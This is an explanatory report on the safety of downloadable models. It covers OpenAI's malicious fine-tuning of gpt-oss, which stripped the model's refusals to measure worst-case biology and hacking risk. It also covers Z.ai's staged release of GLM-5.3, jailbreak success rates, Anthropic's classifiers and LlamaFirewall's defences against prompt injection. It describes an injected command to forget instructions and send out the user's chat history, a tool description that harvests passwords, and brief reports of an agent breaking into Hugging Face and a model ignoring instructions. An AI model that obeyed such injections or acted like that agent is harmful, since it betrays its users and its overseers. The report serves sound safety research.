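Refusal training, TAR and data filtering are attempts to keep a downloaded model safe when other people modify it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to measure how dangerous other people might make it. If even a well-equipped attacker can't turn a model into a serious threat, it matters less that the attacker can remove its safeguards.

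In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still thought more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The company then released two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The tests focused on the larger one, which has about 117 billion weights.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* why the usual tests were not enough. Other developers had estimated the possible harm by counting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but attackers can modify that model.

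### How OpenAI trained the dangerous versions

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but can't build a model of its quality from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $4.2 million, which is within the imagined budget.

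The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests did not drop. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, with the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web while solving problems, because it had found earlier that browsing substantially improves results on such tasks. The training data included public biology questions and OpenAI's own expert material. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore used o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

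OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model could use a command line, standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model. For cybersecurity, they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which almost never refused these tasks.

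The risk threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below this level but was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Results in biology

Four tests measured the skills involved in making a biological weapon. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that are not available online, then introduced errors.

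| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly higher |

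Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80 per cent baseline on the tacit-knowledge test is the score of the experts' most common answer to each question. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher than that.

The one-point lead over o3 means little, because Wallace and colleagues trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on the same test.

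Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the expert baseline. Fine-tuning therefore undid OpenAI's refusal training, as one would expect from the experiments on other chat models. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on most tests because of its limited ability.

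SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The margin of safety in biology was small. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments, describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a model that roughly equals o3 on some tests is also close to that threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores are uncertain by several percentage points.

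### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking skills. On professional-level challenges, the version fine-tuned for cybersecurity scored three points below o3 when each model had twelve attempts, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where they had to plan an attack and carry out each step, but no model completed any of them without hints.

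The methods that worked in biology helped little with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases, and what it found helped only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

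Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on successful solutions by an early version of o3, and had it choose the best of several next steps. Neither method raised the score by more than four points. They estimated from the effect of repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

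### What OpenAI's data filtering achieved

OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology during pretraining. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets.

To measure the effect of cutting the biology data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model that does about as well on general tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no visible effect.

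This is weak evidence against filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document that their filter flagged, whereas halving a dataset would still leave a fact that appears in a thousand documents in about five hundred. Other differences between the two OpenAI models may also have hidden an effect. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter works and another doesn't.

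Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the model lost little from having less biology data, an attacker may gain little by adding more. But they did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as a possible way to make the model more capable. Their comparison is more informative about the ordinary biology text that OpenAI cut by half than about the hazardous documents that it removed completely.

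### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered urgent. It added training data on faulty protocols, created TroubleshootingBench and tested other ways to improve the model's performance.

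METR had made 17 of the recommendations. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. METR says this process did not alter its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked which scores would meet that threshold, and OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing all the evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

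METR was also not asked to consider an important risk, that an attacker might start from somebody else's derivative of gpt-oss. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then fine-tune without having to repeat the earlier training.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI based its decision on two findings. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well, so the release would not significantly advance what people could do with open models.

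The second finding is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If a student can find harmful instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and concluded that existing research was insufficient to determine it for open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

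*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their framework in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and presents evidence of how much risk a release would add. The analyst then considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk and states the remaining uncertainties. Wallace and colleagues specify a threat, compare gpt-oss with existing models and discuss their uncertainties at length. They say much less about defences, such as whether laboratory suppliers would notice someone the model had helped.

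OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested the other open models as published, without the same tools. With equal treatment, the other models would probably have scored higher, and the marginal risk of gpt-oss would have looked smaller. This strengthens the case for release, provided that existing models are the right standard.

The main objection to that standard is that many small additions can amount to a large increase in risk, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) warns of as a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose ten releases each raise the best score of any open model by three points. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total increase is thirty points. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, the standard of comparison keeps rising.

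The standard of comparison for gpt-oss rose while OpenAI was testing it. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had therefore fallen, although OpenAI had not made the model any safer. After its release, other developers could also compare their models with gpt-oss.

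The report's remedy is to decide how much total risk is tolerable before measuring what each release adds. Wallace and colleagues urge developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk for the same reason. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a limit. But if only the developer knows the limit, no one else can see how much of the tolerable risk earlier releases have used up, which is why METR's question about the threshold matters.

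Small additions to risk need not accumulate if defences improve at the same time. According to the report, a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. This is a reason to measure defences regularly, since comparing models doesn't show whether defences have improved.

### How long the result holds

OpenAI's researchers tried malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss and could not make it as capable as o3 overall with the company's methods and tools of mid-2025. They planned the tests around an attacker with a budget in the millions, whereas undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* cost an attacker at most about $200. The limit on gpt-oss's capability therefore survived far more expensive modification than the safeguards in earlier sections. That limit is an estimate of how capable fine-tuning could make the model, and a better method could show that the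 estimate was too low.

Wallace and colleagues name several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by letting the model delegate parts of a task to other agents. Such arrangements belong to the variable periphery, so outsiders can keep improving them without changing the weights.

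*Feyospace-v1*, a September 2026 report on training models for cybersecurity, found that success in capture-the-flag challenges depended heavily on the training method used after pretraining. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 125-billion-weight Qwen model on examples of exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack. The model's score on a test of the skills involved rose from 12.96 to 19.05 per cent, though its two best attempts did not reach the top two of the test's five tiers. The researchers did not test gpt-oss, so the limit OpenAI measured may still be accurate. But their gains make it risky to assume that the small improvement in OpenAI's own cybersecurity experiment was the most anyone could achieve.

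Attackers can also use newer models to improve older ones. OpenAI needed o3 to create its faulty protocols, and someone modifying gpt-oss today can choose from many stronger models. OpenAI treats all three models of the GPT-5.6 generation, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, July 2026). A model that performs below o3 is therefore well behind the current leaders. That makes gpt-oss less attractive to an attacker who can get a better model, but it doesn't lower the absolute risk that OpenAI accepted when it released the weights.

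If the estimate proves wrong, OpenAI can't respond as it did to the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025. Testing had not prevented that problem, but OpenAI corrected it for every user of the service by restoring the previous version. With gpt-oss, it could only offer a corrected version. Well-meaning users would probably switch, but anyone who wanted the dangerous capability would keep the old file. The developer of a downloadable model can therefore be sure that a fix reaches every user only if it makes the fix before release.

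### Safeguards left to other developers

OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card, not a "system card" like those for its hosted products, because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss. OpenAI advises that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own services. The model refuses many harmful requests by default, but OpenAI does not monitor how people use it or block accounts after repeated abuse.

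The model card identifies two weaknesses that developers have to handle themselves. One is that users can more easily trick gpt-oss into breaking a company's standing instructions than they can o4-mini, which OpenAI hosts. OpenAI told gpt-oss-120b not to produce a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, then had users try to trick it into producing the phrase anyway. The model resisted 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini. Companies that rely on such instructions to restrict a chatbot therefore get less protection from gpt-oss.

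The other weakness is in the text where the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI deliberately did not train the model to make this text look harmless, because such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions. As a result, the reasoning may contain false or unsafe statements, and developers should filter or summarise it before showing it to users. OpenAI's choice also lets developers monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, if they build the tools to do so.

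### Later releases

Worst-case fine-tuning before release remains rare, but at least one other company has reported it since gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and sound, on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company reports fine-tuning Inkling and a smaller version to bring out their worst capabilities. NVIDIA, which lists Inkling in its model catalogue, also mentions tests of variants with suppressed refusals.

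Thinking Machines Lab decided to release the models because they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its reasoning resembles OpenAI's, but Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, its ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it would help an attacker. A model with no new dangerous capability can still make an old one easier to use, and test scores alone would not capture this difference.

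The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with what is already available. It also says that one comparison at release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, and it recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations. For a downloaded model, a new evaluation could still warn defenders and inform the next release. Thinking Machines Lab therefore proposes widening access to powerful models in stages, starting with forms such as monitored hosted use, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it.

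## GLM-5.3, a staged release of a model with strong hacking skills

In August 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, tried a short version of such a staged release with its new model, GLM-5.3. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave only selected partners access at first and held back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

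### The release in order

Z.ai published the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but significantly weaker at hacking than the best hosted models (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and gave a few security partners access to it in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the testers, along with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reports that paying customers could also use the model on Z.ai's servers before the weights were released.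 Anyone could download the weights by early September.

Z.ai said it would use the delay to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Only the refusal training is in the weights, and the other measures depend on whoever runs the model. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modify or use the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

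Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes the settings of its coding and hacking tests in detail but gives no results from the safety review. A reader of the card can't tell whether the two weeks changed the model or what finding would have led Z.ai to cancel the release.

### Hacking scores

The table shows Z.ai's results for its own two models, another open-weight model (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and three hosted models.

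| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

The model card labels the Mythos 5 figures "Fable 5", the name of Anthropic's public version of the same model. Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5, which is more plausible for the two exploitation tests because Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from writing exploits.

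CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in a program's source code and confirm it by triggering an error. GLM-5.3 scored highest of six models, but all six were within eight points of one another. Triggering an error also falls far short of finding something an attacker could use. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a result from the CyberGym paper in which people reviewed 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

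ExploitBench measures the next step, turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Because partial progress earns credit, GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent doesn't mean that it fully exploited more than half of the flaws. Kimi K3 scored about 32 per cent without reaching the final capability on any flaw, according to The Batch, while the strongest hosted models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

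On these harder tests GLM-5.3 clearly beat the other open models but remained far behind the leading hosted ones. Z.ai's figures look reliable where outside measurements are available for comparison. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench and later scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent.

### A dangerous capability from further training

According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", which is all the training that follows pretraining. Z.ai gave the model longer and more varied tasks in simulated workplaces, many of which AI agents had built. A separate agent graded the results for use in reinforcement learning.

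Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Z.ai nevertheless calls the hacking skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. Both descriptions fit The Batch's account, in which Z.ai wanted a model that finds flaws but did not intend its score for exploiting them to more than double. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since found that the model's ability to develop attack code also more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

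A safety assessment therefore applies only to the tested weights. Anyone who applied CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 to every model with the same base would have badly underestimated the model Z.ai announced five weeks later. Z.ai had not changed the architecture or pretrained a new model, so examining the most stable parts of the platform would not have revealed the new capability.

Outsiders could in principle do the same, because GLM-5.2's weights are public under a permissive licence. A group with enough expertise and computing power could train them further without telling Z.ai or anyone else. Few groups could match Z.ai's training, and the company has not disclosed its data. But hacking suits this kind of training unusually well, since a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. The model can learn from practice, so deleting texts about hacking from the pretraining data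 might not stop it from learning to hack. OpenAI's cybersecurity fine-tuning of gpt-oss had produced almost no improvement a year earlier, but that result is better evidence about that model and those methods than about post-training in general.

### What outside testers found

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but a model of about the same ability was now free to download.

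Fasano and colleagues also tried to get around the safeguards with simple techniques. In simulated tests, these worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The comparison covers more than refusal training, because the Claude models also have filters on Anthropic's servers, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its training to protect it.

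Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but testers without that interest agree that GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking. On 17 September, CAISI had already rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular set it 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No other open model had done as well in Irregular's tests. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

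The earlier GLM-5.2 shows how much refusals can depend on wording: an attacker who leaves out the motive may not need a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI set without such a purpose. The non-profit SaferAI also saw no refusals on the offensive tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026).

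CAISI did not alter the weights in any of its tests, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

Before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

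The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model may stall in a simulation for lack of long-term planning rather than hacking skill.

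AISI did not try every way of improving the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic's exploit counts suggest that GLM-5.3 largely repeated that jump about five months later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further behind, at six to seven months, on a broader index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

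These lags compare release dates, and a model a few months behind can still be much weaker, as the ExploitGym scores show. But it may also be cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The lower price partly makes up for the difference in skill if an attacker can afford many attempts.

### One model with and without safeguards

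Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. The public can use Fable 5, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. So if a member of the public can't get Fable 5 to produce an exploit, it is because of the safeguards, not a lack of ability.

The main safeguards are classifiers, a kind of guard model that runs alongside Fable 5 and blocks dangerous uses. Anthropic trains them to distinguish four categories of request:

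| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests to create what it calls a safety margin, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can change the margin without retraining Fable 5, and the change applies to every user.

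This works because users can reach Fable 5 only through an interface that Anthropic controls. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run them without the classifiers and get something close to Mythos 5, apart from any trained refusals. Baldwin and Woodard's principle about control of interfaces applies almost literally, since controlling the interface lets Anthropic offer one set of weights as two products.

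Some jailbreaks succeed even though Anthropic controls the interface, so it invites security researchers to report them and has drafted a five-level scale for their severity. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can update its classifiers for everyone, whereas Z.ai can do that only for customers who use GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

The same control means users can lose access overnight. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models on national security grounds, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide. Z.ai used the suspension to advertise GLM-5.2, which no government could switch off in this way.

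Strict safeguards also block defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face, the site's staff tried to investigate with leading US models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. A classifier often can't distinguish a victim's request to analyse an attack from an attacker's.

### What the delay could achieve

Before releasing the weights, Z.ai could give defenders a head start by letting its partners use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in widely used software. The owners of that software could then begin repairs before attackers had the same tool. Two weeks is little time for this, because a software company has to confirm a flaw, write and test a patch, and then wait for its customers to install it.

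Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview gave defenders a longer head start. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during the roughly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The lag between hosted and open models works like a staged release across the whole industry, although no one planned it or can guarantee its length. It also helps some defenders more than others. Volunteers without access to Mythos Preview may have benefited from flaws that others found, but they couldn't use the model to look for their own. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have these tools too, and it has begun auditing selected projects for them.

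The delay also gave Z.ai a chance to retrain GLM-5.3, keep it on its own servers or cancel the release if a partner found it more dangerous than expected. That chance is valuable only if the developer is willing to use it. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before the review was complete, which put pressure on the company to keep to it. A commitment to release the model only if it passed stated tests would have been more convincing.

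Publication ended both advantages. Z.ai can still verify customers and monitor requests on its own service, but anyone who wants to avoid these checks can use a downloaded copy. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones. The staged release covered only the version that Z.ai had tested, so anyone who trains a more dangerous version can publish it the same day.

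The model's size limits private use somewhat. With 753 billion weights, GLM-5.3 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group can rent suitable servers, and Z.ai has also published the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights.

So far there is little public evidence that attackers have benefited. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and investigators who find an attacker's code may have no way to tell which model wrote it.

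## LlamaFirewall and tool permissions, safeguards outside the weights

Z.ai can monitor customers who use GLM-5.3 on its servers, but people who download the model have to supply that kind of protection themselves. Some developers publish software for this. In April 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model made from gpt-oss, that October. Both belong to the variable periphery, so whoever runs the main model can leave them out. The owner of a tool, such as a bank that receives payment orders, can also run its own checks, which stay in place even if someone changes the model.

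### How a model uses a tool

A language model only produces text. To look up a balance or send an email, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to such software, which many companies have since adopted. MCP is an interface in Baldwin and Woodard's sense, because it lets one person build a tool and another build an application without either knowing about the other.

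MCP connects two programs, a host and a server. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server offers tools, and its operator may be a bank, a software company or a volunteer. When the two connect, the server sends the host a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. For instance, a payment tool might require an account number and an amount. The host puts this list in the model's prompt. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the host passes the request to the server and adds the server's reply to the prompt before the model continues.

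Whoever runs the server writes the tool's description, and the model usually can't check it. A dishonest operator could use a weather tool's description to instruct the model to include the user's saved passwords in every request.

The model doesn't need to see passwords or keys. With a remote server, the user typically signs in to the service, which gives the host an access token. This string of characters grants limited permission, for example to read balances but not to make payments, and the host attaches it to each call. A server on the user's own computer often reads a key from the computer's settings instead.

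The model can only propose a tool call. The host decides whether to send it, and the service that owns the account or data decides whether to carry it out. MCP's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but the protocol cannot enforce this, and some hosts let users approve calls in advance. On a private computer the user controls both the model and the host, so only the service's decision is outside the user's control.

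### Instructions hidden in what a tool returns

Tools expose even honest users of an unmodified model to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI travel agent that reads a review site containing a hidden command to forget its instructions and send the user's chat history to another website. The agent may obey, because the user's request and the contents of the web page reach it as one stream of text.

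Refusal training gives little protection here, because requests to forward a file or pay a bill are usually harmless. The traveller also has every reason to keep a filter in place, whereas someone who tampers with a model to strip its refusals would delete the filter too.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes three kinds of defence. A developer can train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in data, can keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions, or can screen the text with a separate detector. Detectors are the easiest to adopt because they require no change to the model or the agent.

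Training a model to resist injections can make it much less useful. The University of Illinois' *SecFid* measured security against injections and fidelity, which falls when a defence discards harmless content. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8 per cent for security and 96.5 per cent for fidelity. The SecAlign training method raised security to 99.3 per cent on two Llama models, but their fidelity was only 71.0 to 73.9 per cent. In 252 scenarios with tools, defences scored 94 to 100 per cent for security and 32 to 73 per cent for fidelity.

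### What LlamaFirewall checks

LlamaFirewall combines several scanners, and a developer can choose which to run and when in the agent's work. Meta uses it in its own products and describes it as a final layer of defence.

| Component | What it checks | Meta's published result |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Text from users and tools | Catches 97.5% of attacks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts |
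| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | Catches 83% of attacks, with 2.5% false alarms |
| CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Finds 79% of insecure code, and 96% of its alarms are correct |
| Custom scanners | Any pattern the developer specifies | Depends on the pattern |

PromptGuard 2 is a small language model that labels text as benign or malicious. It comes in two sizes, which Meta calls 86M and 22M. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the smaller one scans a text in 19.3 milliseconds, compared with 92.4 for the larger, but catches only 88.7 per cent of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Each scan covers at most 512 tokens, so developers have to split longer documents. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends fine-tuning the detector on text from the application it will protect.

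AlignmentCheck looks for attacks that PromptGuard 2 may miss because their wording is ordinary. A large model, Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests, compares the agent's written reasoning and tool calls with what the user asked for. If a user wants hotel reviews and the agent starts sending out the chat history, LlamaFirewall stops it. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental, and it takes much more computation than PromptGuard 2.

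CodeShield uses fixed rules to search code in eight programming languages for known weaknesses. For example, a program might insert whatever a visitor types as an email address directly into a database query, which lets the visitor type a command instead. At Meta's reported rates, if an agent wrote 100 insecure pieces of code, CodeShield would find 79 and raise about three false alarms.

Meta also tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents encounter injected instructions. Across agents built on ten models, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the research, reports that 3.3 per cent of attacks succeeded with PromptGuard 2 alone, compared with 13.7 per cent with the best competing detector. In its model card, Meta makes such comparisons at settings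 that reduce the agents' usefulness by 3 per cent.

### Later tests of the detectors

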